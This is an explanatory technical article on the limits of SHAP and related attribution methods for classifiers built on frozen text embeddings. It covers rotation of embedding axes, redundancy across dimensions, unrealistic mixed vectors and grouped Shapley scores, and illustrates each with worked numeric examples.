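# Why SHAP and similar methods explain little about classifiers built on text embeddings, and what can be used instead

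## Text embeddings, classifiers built on them, and SHAP

A text classifier sorts texts into classes, such as positive and negative reviews, or gives them a score. Many text classifiers work in two steps. First, an encoder, usually a large neural network already trained by someone else, turns the text into a text embedding, which is a list of often several hundred numbers. The list has the same length for every text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Then a much smaller model, the classifier head, predicts the class or score from the embedding. To explain a classifier's decisions, people often use SHAP, a family of methods that score how much each input contributed to a given prediction. These scores are easy to interpret when the inputs have names, such as temperature or blood pressure, but the inputs of a classifier head are coordinates that have only numbers.

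### From a review to a class

An encoder reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its first layer replaces each token with a vector, and the later layers adjust each vector based on the other tokens. This produces one vector per token, so longer texts have more vectors. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025) describes a last step that reduces these vectors to a single vector of fixed size, the embedding, for instance by averaging them. After averaging, every token contributes to every number in the embedding.

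*Sentence-BERT* (2019), a method for training encoders so that distances between embeddings reflect meaning, uses averaging by default. One of its training schemes uses three sentences at a time: an anchor, a sentence that should lie near it and one that should lie farther away. Training adjusts the network to make the first distance smaller than the second. People mostly compare finished embeddings by cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. The training scheme constrains where texts lie relative to one another but does not assign a meaning to any individual coordinate.

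Novoa-Paradela, Fontenla-Romero and Guijarro-Berdiñas (2023), in *Explained anomaly detection in text reviews*, built a typical system of this kind. They wanted to find Amazon reviews that have nothing to do with the product they stand under. An encoder called MPNet turned each review into 768 numbers, and a separate model, trained only on embeddings of genuine reviews of a product, flagged the reviews whose embeddings did not fit. In symbols,

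$$f(\text{text}) = g(h(\text{text})),$$

where $h$ is the encoder, $g$ the head and $f$ the whole classifier. The simplest head is linear: it multiplies each of the 768 numbers by a weight and adds up the products. The experiments in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) use exactly this, with a frozen encoder (one whose parameters stay as they are while the head trains) and a single linear layer on top. Other heads are more flexible. For a study of accident reports, *Structuring occupational accident narratives for cross-sector safety analysis* (2026), researchers put three different heads on the same frozen encoder: logistic regression, a random forest and XGBoost, the last two of which combine many decision trees. The encoder can also be a large language model. In *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) the vector of the last token serves as the embedding, and a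 small head reads it.

One reason to build classifiers this way is that they take little computation to train. The encoder, which takes the most, is already trained, and a developer needs to encode each text only once to try out any number of heads. *Semantically Rich, Metrically Affect-Blind* (2026) tested eleven frozen encoders, with embeddings of 384 to 2,560 dimensions and training sets of 4,000 sentences. The experiments ran on a two-core processor without a graphics card, and each head trained in seconds. Embeddings also turn text into a table with a fixed number of columns, which most classical machine-learning models expect. The resulting classifiers often perform well, too. When Novoa-Paradela and colleagues mixed reviews of one product with reviews of products from other categories, their detectors reached average F1 scores (a measure that combines precision and recall) between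 92 and 97 percent.

### What SHAP computes

Feature attribution divides one prediction among the input features. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the result as a list of numbers, one per feature, that distributes credit or blame for the prediction. They distinguish it from causal analysis, which concerns what would happen if someone intervened on the feature. Other well-known attribution methods besides SHAP are LIME, which fits a small linear model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, and Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one.

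Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP. They took its central idea from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint cost or gain among players. In SHAP the features are the players and the model's output is the amount to divide. Put the features in a random order, add them one at a time, and note how much the output changes when feature $i$ joins. The average of that change over all possible orders is the feature's Shapley value:

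$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all features and $|N|$ is the number of features. $S$ runs over every subset that does not contain $i$, including the empty set. $v(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present, so the square bracket is the change in output when feature $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With three features, the empty set has weight 1/3, each of the other two features alone has weight 1/6, and the pair has weight 1/3.

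The formula leaves open what it means for a feature to be absent. A model with three inputs cannot run on two, so something has to stand in for the third. That is the job of the background, a set of reference inputs, often a sample of the training data. To compute $v(S)$, SHAP software commonly keeps the features in $S$ at their actual values, fills in the others from the background inputs, and averages the outputs. With no feature present, $v$ is then the average prediction over the background. With all of them present it is the actual prediction $f(x)$. Each order of adding features leads from the first number to the second, so the scores must add up to the difference:

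$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)],$$

where $X$ is an input drawn from the background. A SHAP score is therefore always relative. It tells how far a feature moved this prediction away from the average one, and a different background gives different scores.

Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing absent features, Shapley values are the only additive scores with three properties: the scores add up to the prediction, a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) found several such representations in the literature, each defining $v$ differently, and showed that they give very different results. One of them averages only over data points that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. They tested it on a linear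 model of diabetes progression that did not use seven of its ten inputs, and the unused inputs still received nonzero scores. When they filled in absent features from a fixed reference input instead, those seven inputs got exactly zero. Two analysts can therefore compute "SHAP values" correctly for the same prediction and get different scores.

Exact computation is also expensive. Three features have 8 subsets, while 768 have $2^{768}$, and Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *SHAP values for Explaining CNN-based Text Classification Models*, put the point where exact calculation becomes intractable at about 100 features. Software therefore samples subsets or exploits the structure of a particular kind of model. Linear models need neither. If the absent features take their values from the background as above, the score of feature $j$ is simply

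$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]),$$

its weight times its distance from the average. (Lundberg and Lee's paper gives the model's intercept as the starting point for the sum in this case. The starting point has to be the average prediction, and the two coincide only if the weighted averages of the features cancel out.)

### A machine with three sensors

Suppose a linear model watches over a pump and computes a fault score from three sensors. It raises an alarm when the score passes 0.8. The intercept is −2.0, and the other numbers, all invented, are these:

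| Sensor | Weight | Average | Today | SHAP score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 0.02 | 70 | 85 | 0.02 × 15 = +0.30 |
| Pressure (bar) | 0.10 | 6.0 | 5.5 | 0.10 × (−0.5) = −0.05 |
| Vibration (mm/s) | 0.15 | 2 | 6 | 0.15 × 4 = +0.60 |

The model's average output is 1.4 + 0.6 + 0.3 − 2.0 = 0.30. Today's output is 1.7 + 0.55 + 0.9 − 2.0 = 1.15, which triggers an alarm. The three scores add up to the difference, 0.85, and vibration accounts for most of it. If vibration returned to its average, the output would fall to 0.55 and the alarm would stop. If only the temperature returned to its average, the output would be 0.85 and the alarm would continue.

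Because the formula measures from the average and not from zero, the SHAP score doesn't depend on the units. It is 0.30 whether the model uses Celsius or Fahrenheit, while the raw product of weight and temperature is 1.7 in Celsius and about 2.06 in Fahrenheit. Sundararajan and Najmi list this independence from units among the desirable properties of an attribution method, and they use temperature as their example.

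The order in which features join makes no difference in a linear model. It matters if the model also adds 0.4 whenever the temperature is above 80 and the vibration is above 5. Suppose no machine in the background passes either limit. Then whichever of the two features joins second is credited with the whole 0.4. Each joins second in half of the orders, so each gains 0.2, and the scores become +0.50 for temperature, −0.05 for pressure and +0.80 for vibration.

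An engineer can use these scores. Strong vibration suggests a worn bearing or a loose mount, so she can check the sensor with a handheld meter, open the pump's housing, and replace the bearing if necessary. The arithmetic alone would not make the scores useful. She also has to know what each feature means before she sees any score, and be able to check the feature or act on it.

Data from chemical plants offer the same two advantages. *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (Gravanis, Kyriakou and colleagues, 2026) applied SHAP to a neural network that recognises faults in a simulated chemical plant from 53 measurements and valve settings. For a disturbance in the reactor's cooling water, SHAP gave the highest scores to the reactor temperature, the cooling-water flow and the cooling water's outlet temperature, which is where a process engineer would look. For another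 fault, SHAP and Integrated Gradients picked out different variables. Gravanis and colleagues plotted all four and found that the two SHAP had picked strayed further from normal operation. They could compare the explanations with the plant data in this way, although the result does not prove that SHAP was right about the network.

The best evidence that such scores can guide action comes from a semiconductor factory. In *Using Explainable Artificial Intelligence to Improve Process Quality*, Senoner, Netland and Feuerriegel (2022) trained a model on 957 production batches at Hitachi ABB, with 3,614 parameters such as gas flow and average pressure, and tested it on another 240 batches. They used SHAP scores to choose two processes to improve and what to change in each. In a field experiment, these changes cut yield loss by 21.7 percent compared with the average in their sample. The experiment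 was necessary because SHAP scores describe what the model has learned, and a parameter can affect a model's predictions without affecting yield in the factory.

SHAP scores are easy to misread even when the features are named sensors. *On Utilization of Edge-AI for condition monitoring towards predictive maintenance* (2026), a case study from a dairy plant, warns that a negative score means the sensor moved the prediction towards the "normal" class, not that it made the model less accurate. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026) states that using a SHAP plot to decide whether to replace a tool takes domain expertise, which many workshops do not have at hand.

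### Three places to apply attribution in a text classifier

SHAP needs a function and a list of features, and a classifier of the form $g(h(\text{text}))$ offers more than one choice of both. Much of the confusion about "SHAP on text" comes from mixing them up. The scores in this table are invented:

| What receives a score | What "absent" means | What the explanation looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding dimensions | The coordinate takes its value from the embeddings of other texts | "dimension 212: +0.31" |
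| Tokens | The word is masked or missing from the text | "snack: +0.31" |
| Named concepts | The property takes a reference value | "mentions food: +0.31" |

Scores for embedding dimensions explain only the head $g$, not the encoder. They are like the scores in the sensor example, with 768 columns instead of three, and an analyst who passes the head and its input table to a SHAP library will get them by default. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also contrast embeddings with industrial sensors. They argue that the variables of an embedding do not correspond to anything like a temperature or a pressure, so knowing which of them had the most influence would be of no use. Zhao and colleagues make the same criticism of both LIME and SHAP. The scores also depend on the choice of axes, since rotating the axes would give different scores for the same decision.

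Scores for tokens explain the whole classifier $f$. SHAP masks or removes some of the tokens, records how the output changes, and computes a value for each token (Zia and Malik, 2026, *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*). Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also used SHAP this way. For one review that their system had correctly accepted as being about chocolate bars, the most influential words were "snack" and "tasting". Their paper dismisses scores for embedding variables but calls SHAP's word scores quite understandable, which is consistent because the features differ. The totals can also differ, since scores for dimensions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction over background embeddings, while scores for tokens add up to the prediction minus the output for a text with every token masked.

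Concepts are properties that a person can name. Researchers represent a concept as either a direction in the embedding space or a feature built for it. Opitz and colleagues describe embeddings in which a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions about the text, such as whether it is about sports, and each answer fills one dimension. A score for a dimension of such an embedding is therefore a score for a concept. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) mentions a SHAP variant for sensor recordings, C-SHAP, which scores concepts instead of the single data points or segments that other variants score.

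SHAP scores for a network's internal features can sometimes be traced back to phrases in the text. Zhao and colleagues computed such scores for a convolutional network, which slides small filters over the text. Each filter keeps only its strongest response, which comes from one identifiable phrase of one to three words, so the researchers could assign each feature's score to a phrase such as "no problems". This doesn't work for an averaged embedding, because each of its coordinates mixes contributions from the whole text.

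### Faithfulness and simulatability

An explanation that people can read may still be wrong about the classifier. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier computes. Lundberg and Lee use the word this way to describe how well a simple explanation model matches the original model. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues also had GPT-3, a language model, write explanations for their system's decisions. GPT-3 received a description of the task, the review and the resulting class, but had no access to the classifier. Its explanations read well, but any agreement with the actual computation would be coincidental. SHAP scores for the dimensions of a linear head are faithful, since they follow exactly from the head's weights and the chosen background, but hardly anyone can read them.

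Simulatability is how well someone who has seen the explanations can predict the classifier's output on new texts. To measure it, Novoa-Paradela and colleagues first showed people 20 reviews with the system's decisions and asked them to predict its decisions on 10 others. The participants then saw the 20 reviews again, with explanations, and repeated the 10 predictions. The change in their accuracy is the effect of the explanations. A prediction counts as correct if it matches the classifier's decision, even when the classifier is wrong about the review. A participant might score well with a rough rule such as "reviews that mention chocolate pass", which leaves out most of how the classifier gets from the 768 numbers to its decision.

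## Why scores for embedding dimensions say little

Two research teams that needed explanations for practical purposes have argued against scoring embedding dimensions because the dimensions have no names that a reader could understand. Zhao and colleagues worked in the model-risk department of Wells Fargo, an American bank. Banks use text classifiers to identify complaints and detect fraud, and they must explain their models to users and regulators. Novoa-Paradela and colleagues wanted to give a reason for every review their system accepted or flagged. Other work gives three further reasons against scoring the dimensions: the axes are partly arbitrary, the useful information is spread over hundreds of them, and SHAP tests combinations of coordinates that no text produces.

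### Dimensions without names

LIME, SHAP and similar methods assign a score to each column the model receives. If the columns are word counts, each score belongs to a word, and anyone can understand it. An embedding replaces what may be tens of thousands of these columns with a few hundred unnamed ones. Zhao and colleagues write that the scores are then confusing because they belong to "embedding columns" rather than to words or phrases.

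Zhao and colleagues object to translating the scores back into words, because this means going from a space with few dimensions to one with many, and no theory supports the step. If an embedding has 100 dimensions and the vocabulary has 20,000 words, countless different sets of word scores would fit the same 100 numbers. Later work has weakened this objection. In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) explain an image classifier in two steps. They first divide the prediction among parts of an inner layer, then divide each part's share among the pixels of the image, so that the total stays the same. For Shapley values, this requires an approximation. However, people still end up looking at a picture with the important pixels marked, and the inner layer is only an intermediate step.

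Novoa-Paradela and colleagues base their argument on the comparison with industrial sensors. The engineer in the pump example could check the vibration reading and replace a bearing, but someone who learns that dimension 212 contributed +0.31 has nothing similar to check. She also can't change that dimension on its own, because if she edits one word of the review, the encoder recomputes the other tokens' vectors too, and practically all 768 numbers change.

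Search engines that compare embeddings have the same problem. Pasin et al. write of such systems, "We do not know the meaning of the dimensions", and add that nobody knows why a dimension has the value it has, or whether the system needs it. They still describe each dimension as encoding a latent feature of the text that nobody has identified yet. Further study could identify such features where they exist, and some dimensions do follow recognisable properties, but there is reason to doubt that every dimension has a feature of its own.

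### Rotating the axes

Take an encoder whose training objective depends only on dot products, cosines or distances between embeddings. The scheme with an anchor sentence in *Sentence-BERT* is an example, because it only compares two distances. Now rotate all the embeddings, which means multiplying each of them by a matrix $Q$ with $Q^\top Q = I$. For any two embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$(Qa)\cdot(Qb) = a^\top Q^\top Q\,b = a\cdot b.$$

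Rotation preserves all dot products, lengths, cosines and distances. The training objective therefore has the same value for the rotated encoder as for the original, and gives no reason to prefer either.

The head can be adjusted to match. If $g$ is the head for the original embeddings, let $g'(z) = g(Q^\top z)$, which turns a rotated embedding back and then applies $g$. Then

$$g'(Q\,h(\text{text})) = g(Q^\top Q\,h(\text{text})) = g(h(\text{text})),$$

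so the two classifiers agree on every text that anyone could write. For a linear head, the adjustment simply rotates the weights from $w$ to $Qw$. With a background of zero, the SHAP score of coordinate $j$ is its weight times its value. After the rotation this product is $(Qw)_j\,(Qx)_j$, where $x$ is the original embedding. The sum of the products is the same as before, but the individual products generally are not.

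Here is an example with two dimensions, a zero background and no intercept (values rounded to two decimals):

| Axes | Embedding | Weights | SHAP scores | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (3, 1) | (2, −1) | 6 and −1 | 5 |
| Turned by 45 degrees | (2.83, −1.41) | (0.71, −2.12) | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| First axis along the weights | (2.24, 2.24) | (2.24, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 |

With the original axes, dimension 1 counts strongly towards the class and dimension 2 counts slightly against it. After a 45-degree rotation, both dimensions count towards the class, the second more than the first. If the first axis is instead aligned with the weights, the second dimension has no effect. Each description is correct for its own classifier, yet all three classifiers classify every text the same way.

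Depending on the angle, the first score can take any value between $\tfrac12(5-\sqrt{50}) \approx -1.04$ and $\tfrac12(5+\sqrt{50}) \approx 6.04$, and the two scores always sum to 5. With 768 dimensions, one choice of axes puts the whole contribution on a single dimension, and another splits it into 768 equal parts. Using a nonzero background doesn't remove this dependence on the axes, because the average embedding rotates with the others.

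Engineers rotate embeddings in practice. *When Is 0.1% Enough?* (2026), a paper on compressing embeddings, lists random rotation and principal component analysis (PCA) among the steps that can be applied to embeddings without retraining the encoder. PCA rotates the axes towards the directions in which the data vary most, then drops the axes with the least variation. A developer who adds either step to save storage may get nearly the same predictions but entirely different scores for the dimensions.

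Chormai and colleagues use this freedom by inserting a rotation into a trained image network, followed immediately by the reverse rotation, which leaves the network's output unchanged. They then search for the axes with the greatest relevance for a prediction. Given only the embedding in the table, their criterion would select the axis that scores 6.04. In one network, a related method of theirs divided the evidence for "basketball" into four groups of axes, which responded to the court, the players' outfits, their faces and the ball. Both methods work only because the network's behaviour does not determine how much each axis contributes.

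The axes of real encoders are not completely arbitrary, though. Many operations inside a network and common training algorithms treat each coordinate separately, which can favour some axes over others. Matryoshka training does this on purpose, by making the first 64 numbers of an embedding useful by themselves, as well as the first 128, and so on. *To MRL or not to MRL* (Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues, 2026) found that the first dimensions of encoders trained this way vary much more between texts than those of encoders trained without it. A rotation would spoil this order and make the encoder do worse on its training objective.

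The effect of rotating the embeddings also depends on the type of head. Logistic regression trained with the usual penalty on the squared length of the weights learns rotated weights and makes the same predictions. A random forest splits on one coordinate at a time, so retraining it on rotated embeddings would produce a somewhat different classifier. Both the forest and its scores therefore depend on the axes it was given. The rotation argument shows that the usual training objective gives no reason to expect meaning along any particular axis, but an axis could still have acquired a meaning in some other way.

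### Why changing units is harmless

The rotation argument doesn't count against scores for sensor data, even though the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit is also arbitrary, because Shapley values stay the same when each variable is re-encoded separately. Owen and Prieur (2016) proved this in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* for Shapley values that divide up the variance of a model's output. If we replace each input with an invertible function of that input alone and rewrite the model to match, every input keeps its share of the variance.

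The inputs enter the Shapley formula only through $v(S)$, which Owen and Prieur define as the variance explained by knowing the inputs in $S$. Anyone who knows a temperature in Celsius also knows it in Fahrenheit, so changing the units changes no $v(S)$ and therefore no Shapley value. Amoukou, Salaün and Brunel (2022) state the same result for the scores of a single prediction in *Accurate Shapley Values for explaining tree-based models*, for transformations that are smooth and have smooth inverses. The transformation doesn't have to be linear, so an engineer could replace pressure with its logarithm. The result also holds when SHAP fills in absent features from background data, because today's temperature combined with yesterday's pressure is the same physical state in any units.

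In the two-dimensional example, a change of units might make dimension 1 ten times larger and its weight ten times smaller. The embedding becomes (30, 1), the weights become (0.2, −1), and the scores are still 6 and −1.

A rotation is different because each new coordinate mixes the old ones, so "dimension 1 present, dimension 2 absent" describes a different vector. With the original axes, SHAP applies the head to (3, 0) and (0, 1) and gets 6 and −1. With the axes turned by 45 degrees, it applies the head to vectors that are (2, 2) and (1, −1) in the original coordinates and gets 2 and 3. The total is always 5 because rotation doesn't change the vector with both dimensions present or the one with neither.

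Amoukou and colleagues' result also applies to variables that are vectors. Suppose a classifier reads a review's embedding together with its star rating. If the analyst treats the entire embedding as one feature, rotating the embedding does not change that feature's score. But adding up the separate scores of the 768 dimensions does not always give the same score. Amoukou and colleagues tested this kind of addition on categorical variables, which models often receive as several yes-or-no columns. In their simulation, the sum of the column scores often had the opposite sign to the variable's own score.

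### Hundreds of small contributions

Even if every dimension had a name, a reader would have to interpret hundreds of small scores. This problem arose in *The power of context* (Bakowski, 2026), which trained a random forest to recognise a Hindi word's origin from its 200-dimensional embedding. The data were 135 pairs of synonyms, with one word in each pair from Sanskrit and the other from Persian or Arabic. Over 100,000 random splits into training and test words, the forest was correct about 88 percent of the time.

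SHAP showed no dimension with a large effect. Even the most important one changed the output by only −0.10 to +0.06. When Bakowski trained forests on just the first 50 dimensions, they reached slightly more than 80 percent, and 50 randomly chosen dimensions gave similar results. Bakowski concludes from the SHAP plot that some dimensions are strongly associated with origin, but does not identify what they represent. The linguistic findings came from the words themselves. For example, the forest often misclassified common words such as those for "water" and "dream", but reliably recognised pairs with a strong social meaning, such as the two words for "nation".

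Embeddings of whole texts are similarly redundant. In *Randomly Removing 50% of Dimensions in Text Embeddings has Minimal Impact*, Takeshita, Takeshita and colleagues (2025) tested six encoders on 14 search tasks and 12 classification tasks. They deleted dimensions at random and repeated this with ten different selections. With half of the dimensions gone, the embeddings kept about 95 percent of their original performance in classification and 90 percent in search, and it hardly mattered which half was missing. MPNet, the encoder that Novoa-Paradela and colleagues used, kept 96.6 percent in classification. When the researchers instead halved its embeddings with PCA, which chooses new axes before deleting any, it kept 99.6 percent.

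Takeshita and colleagues also deleted dimensions one at a time. For MPNet, no deletion moved the average classification score by more than about a tenth of a percentage point. Performance fell slightly after 522 of these deletions and rose slightly after the other 246. They suggest that deleting dimensions at random does little harm because it removes helpful and harmful ones together. They also tested whether strong correlations between dimensions or a few dimensions with extreme values explained the result, and found that neither did.

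*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) compared keeping the first dimensions with keeping random ones and found no difference that affected the results. Takeshita and colleagues (2026) tested eight published encoders and ten they trained themselves. The embeddings performed well until about 80 percent of their dimensions were removed, even without Matryoshka training.

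These experiments measure how well a task can be done with fewer dimensions, not which dimensions a given head uses. In the classification tasks, the evaluation trains a new head on the shortened embeddings, and this head can make up for the missing dimensions. A head trained on all 768 dimensions is unlikely to rely mostly on a few of them, since so many carry usable information. Bakowski's forest, for example, did not. SHAP plots often show only the ten or twenty largest scores. If the 768 scores of a prediction followed a bell curve around zero, the twenty largest would make up only about 8 percent of the total, ignoring signs.

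When developers train the encoder together with the head, a few dimensions can be enough to classify well. *Few Dimensions are Enough* (2025) trained BERT, a widely used encoder, this way and then classified with only a few dimensions of its output. The best two or three did about as well as all of them on every task except MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The spread of information across dimensions is therefore a stronger objection to scores for frozen encoders than for encoders trained on the task. Short lists of dimensions can still mislead, though. Several different pairs did about equally well, so a high score for one pair does not mean the classifier needs it.

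The spread of the scores also depends on the axes. A linear head that separates two classes uses only one direction in the embedding space, that of its weights. If an axis pointed that way, one dimension would receive the whole score, as in the last row of the table. Hundreds of small scores therefore mean that the encoder's axes don't line up with that direction, not that the head's decision is complicated.

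### Vectors that no text produces

When SHAP fills in absent coordinates from background texts, it might combine 300 coordinates from a review of chocolate bars with 468 from a review of a gaming mouse. Usually no text has such an embedding. For example, many encoders scale every embedding to length 1. The vectors (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6) both have that length, but combining the first coordinate of the first vector with the second coordinate of the second gives (0.6, −0.6), which has length 0.85, so such an encoder can't produce it from any text.

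The problem comes from an approximation. Zhao and colleagues explain that $v(S)$ was originally defined as the conditional average over inputs that agree with $x$ on the features in $S$. This average is hard to compute, so Lundberg and Lee approximated it using background values. Zhao and colleagues warn that the approximation does not always give reasonable results. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two versions give the same scores only if the features are independent of one another.

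How much harm this does depends on the head. A linear head applies the same formula everywhere, so the strange vectors do no damage. A random forest or neural network had no training data near them, so its outputs there may mean little. Sarpong and Commey point out that if the output falls when a feature is removed, the feature may have been important, or the input may simply have become implausible. The detector of Novoa-Paradela and colleagues would be an especially hard case. It is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an embedding and then reconstructs it, and it flags the embeddings it reconstructs badly. Since it is designed to flag vectors unlike those of genuine reviews, it might well flag SHAP's mixtures for that reason alone.

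The conditional average avoids the mixtures but creates other problems. Sundararajan and Najmi worked out what happens when an analyst computes it directly from the data. An embedding's coordinates are decimal numbers that practically never repeat, so fixing one at its exact value leaves the text under examination as the only match. The first coordinate to be fixed therefore gets the entire difference between the average prediction and the actual one, and all later coordinates get nothing. Every coordinate comes first equally often, so all 768 receive the same score, whatever the head computes. The analyst can accept approximate matches instead, but in Sundararajan and Najmi's tests the scores then changed with how close a match had to be.

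Even with a perfect estimate of the conditional average, unused inputs can still receive credit, as they did in the diabetes model. Owen and Prieur calculate how much for a model that outputs its first input and never uses the second. If the two inputs have a correlation of $\rho$, the second receives $\rho^2/2$ of the importance, which is 32 percent for a correlation of 0.8.

Correlation can also make the scores of a linear head arbitrary, even without rotation. Suppose two dimensions have almost the same value on every text, and the value on this text is 3. Heads with weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) all predict about 6, but the two dimensions' scores are 6 and 0, 3 and 3, and 0 and 6 respectively. Details of the training determine which scores an analyst sees. Such close pairs may be uncommon. In an encoder that Takeshita and colleagues trained for a 2025 study, the average correlation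 between dimensions was only about 0.09, measured on 10,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. But low correlations between pairs don't make SHAP's mixtures realistic, because a constraint such as a fixed vector length involves all the coordinates at once.

### Which objections apply to other methods

Every attribution method that scores embedding dimensions one by one has the same problems: the dimensions have no names, the axes are arbitrary, and the contributions are spread thinly. For a linear head, Integrated Gradients gives the same scores as SHAP if both start from the same reference input, so the table above applies to it unchanged. For other heads, Integrated Gradients multiplies each coordinate's distance from the reference by an average gradient. Rotating the axes preserves the sum of these products but not the individual products. Chormai and colleagues obtain scores of the same form from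 other gradient-based methods. LIME fits one weight per coordinate, and rotating the axes generally changes those weights too. A plain gradient points in the same direction whatever the axes, but its coordinates depend on them.

The mixed vectors are a narrower problem, and SHAP is not the only method that produces them. Occlusion does too, because it replaces a few features at a time and records how the output changes. LIME usually perturbs the embedding at random, and the perturbed vectors need not belong to any text. A plain gradient uses only the actual embedding. Integrated Gradients follows a straight line from the reference to the embedding. Most points on that line may belong to no text, but a rotation does not change the line. With SHAP and a non-linear head, a rotation changes both which vectors the method tests and how it divides the total.

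Only the choice between background values and conditional averages is specific to SHAP and other Shapley methods. Using background values tests the head on vectors it was not meant to handle, and using conditional averages can give credit to dimensions the head does not use.

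## What scores for embedding dimensions can still do

Scores for embedding dimensions have some uses that don't require interpreting individual dimensions. In a model that mixes text with ordinary variables, an analyst can treat the whole embedding as a single feature. A developer can compare scores between encoders or over time. A stronger defence of the scores is that training gives some dimensions a meaning of their own, and research from late 2026 on the neurons inside language models is a reason to reconsider that idea.

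### The text as one feature

Suppose a shop predicts whether a customer will return a product from the embedding of her review, her star rating and the price. The head reads 770 columns, but an analyst may only want to know how much the text counted next to the rating and the price. She can let the 768 text columns join and leave together, so that the Shapley formula has three players instead of 770. Amoukou and colleagues give the general formula for a group $C$ among $p$ columns:

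$$\phi_C = \frac{1}{p-|C|+1}\sum_{k=0}^{p-|C|}\binom{p-|C|}{k}^{-1}\sum_{|S|=k}\bigl[v(S\cup C)-v(S)\bigr],$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of $k$ columns outside the group. This is the ordinary Shapley value with the group as one player.

The grouped score does not depend on the axes. Let $e$ be the embedding, $r$ the other inputs and $T$ any invertible function, such as a rotation. The re-encoded model is $\tilde f(r,u) = f(r, T^{-1}(u))$. When the text is present, this model receives $T(e)$, recovers $e$ and then computes the same output as the original model. When the text is absent, it receives $T(e')$, where $e'$ is the embedding of a background text, and recovers $e'$ in the same way. The formula always keeps or replaces the embedding as a whole, so every $v(S)$ it uses stays the same, and so does the score. The same argument covers stretching each dimension by a different factor,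 or PCA that keeps all its axes. It does not cover PCA that drops some axes, because that step has no exact inverse.

Adding up the scores of the individual dimensions can give a different result from scoring the whole text as one player. Take $f = t\cdot a\cdot b$, where $t$ is an ordinary variable and $a$ and $b$ are two text dimensions. All three equal 1 and the background is 0, so the output is 1 if all three are present and 0 otherwise. The player that joins last therefore gets all the credit. With three players, each joins last in a third of the orders, so the two text dimensions together receive 2/3. If the text is one player, it joins last in half of the orders and receives 1/2.

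| Method | Text | $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions scored singly, then added | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| The same after turning the text axes by 45 degrees | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Text as one feature, any axes | 1/2 | 1/2 |

In the middle row, the new text coordinates are $(a+b)/\sqrt2 = \sqrt2$ and $(b-a)/\sqrt2 = 0$. The second equals its background value and scores zero, so the first and $t$ split the credit equally. Turning the text axes has therefore changed the score of $t$, which isn't part of the embedding. The distortion grows with the number of dimensions. If the product contained $k$ text dimensions, their separate scores would add up to $k/(k+1)$, leaving only $1/(k+1)$ for $t$.

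The two methods agree for any head that adds a text part to a part for the other variables, such as a linear head. They can differ only if the head combines one of those other variables with two or more text dimensions at once, as decision trees and neural networks routinely do. In the simulation described earlier, Amoukou and colleagues found that adding up the column scores also distorted the scores of the ordinary variables, with large errors for almost all of the 1,000 observations. They recommend the grouped score.

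Grouping also has practical advantages. With only three players, SHAP values are easy to calculate exactly. The embeddings that replace an absent text all come from real texts, which avoids the mixed vectors discussed above, although SHAP may still pair a furious review with a five-star rating. However, a score of +0.4 for "the review" doesn't show what in the review mattered. A shop can use the score to judge whether the text is worth including in the model, but a customer who asks about a decision needs a different kind of explanation.

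### Pruning, comparing encoders and noticing drift

A developer who wants smaller embeddings could rank the dimensions by their average absolute SHAP score and delete the lowest. She doesn't need to know what the dimensions mean, since she can check the accuracy afterwards. But the method has to work better than random deletion and PCA, which take very little compute and did little harm in the experiments of Takeshita and colleagues. SHAP rankings can also go wrong when dimensions duplicate each other. If two nearly identical dimensions contribute 3 points each, deleting every dimension below 4 removes both and loses all 6 points.

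The scores could also reveal data drift, a change in the incoming texts after training. For a linear head, if the average embedding moves by $\delta$, the average score of dimension $j$ moves by $w_j\delta_j$. With weights of (1, 1) and a shift of (1, −1), the two average scores change by +1 and −1 but the average prediction stays the same, so a developer who monitored only the average prediction would miss the shift. The developer could detect it by monitoring the raw coordinates, but would also get alarms from coordinates that the head ignores.

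How easily a shift shows up in individual coordinates also depends on the axes. A shift of length 1 is easy to spot if it falls on a single coordinate, but if it is spread evenly over 768 coordinates, each moves by only 0.036, which may be too little to distinguish from noise. The distance between the old and new average embeddings is 1 in both cases, so it is a more dependable way to detect a shift. With either method, the developer has to read some of the new texts to find out what has changed.

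Mohammed Ali and Yousif (2025), in *Interpretable Multi-Label Classification of Human- and Large Language Model-Generated Texts*, used dimension scores to compare encoders. They sorted 147,834 texts by origin into 18 classes, one for human authors and 17 for families of language models. Four encoders supplied the embeddings and XGBoost did the classifying, with accuracies between 87 and 89 percent. (These may be too high. The researchers duplicated texts from rare classes before they split the data, so copies of one text could end up in both the training and the test set.)

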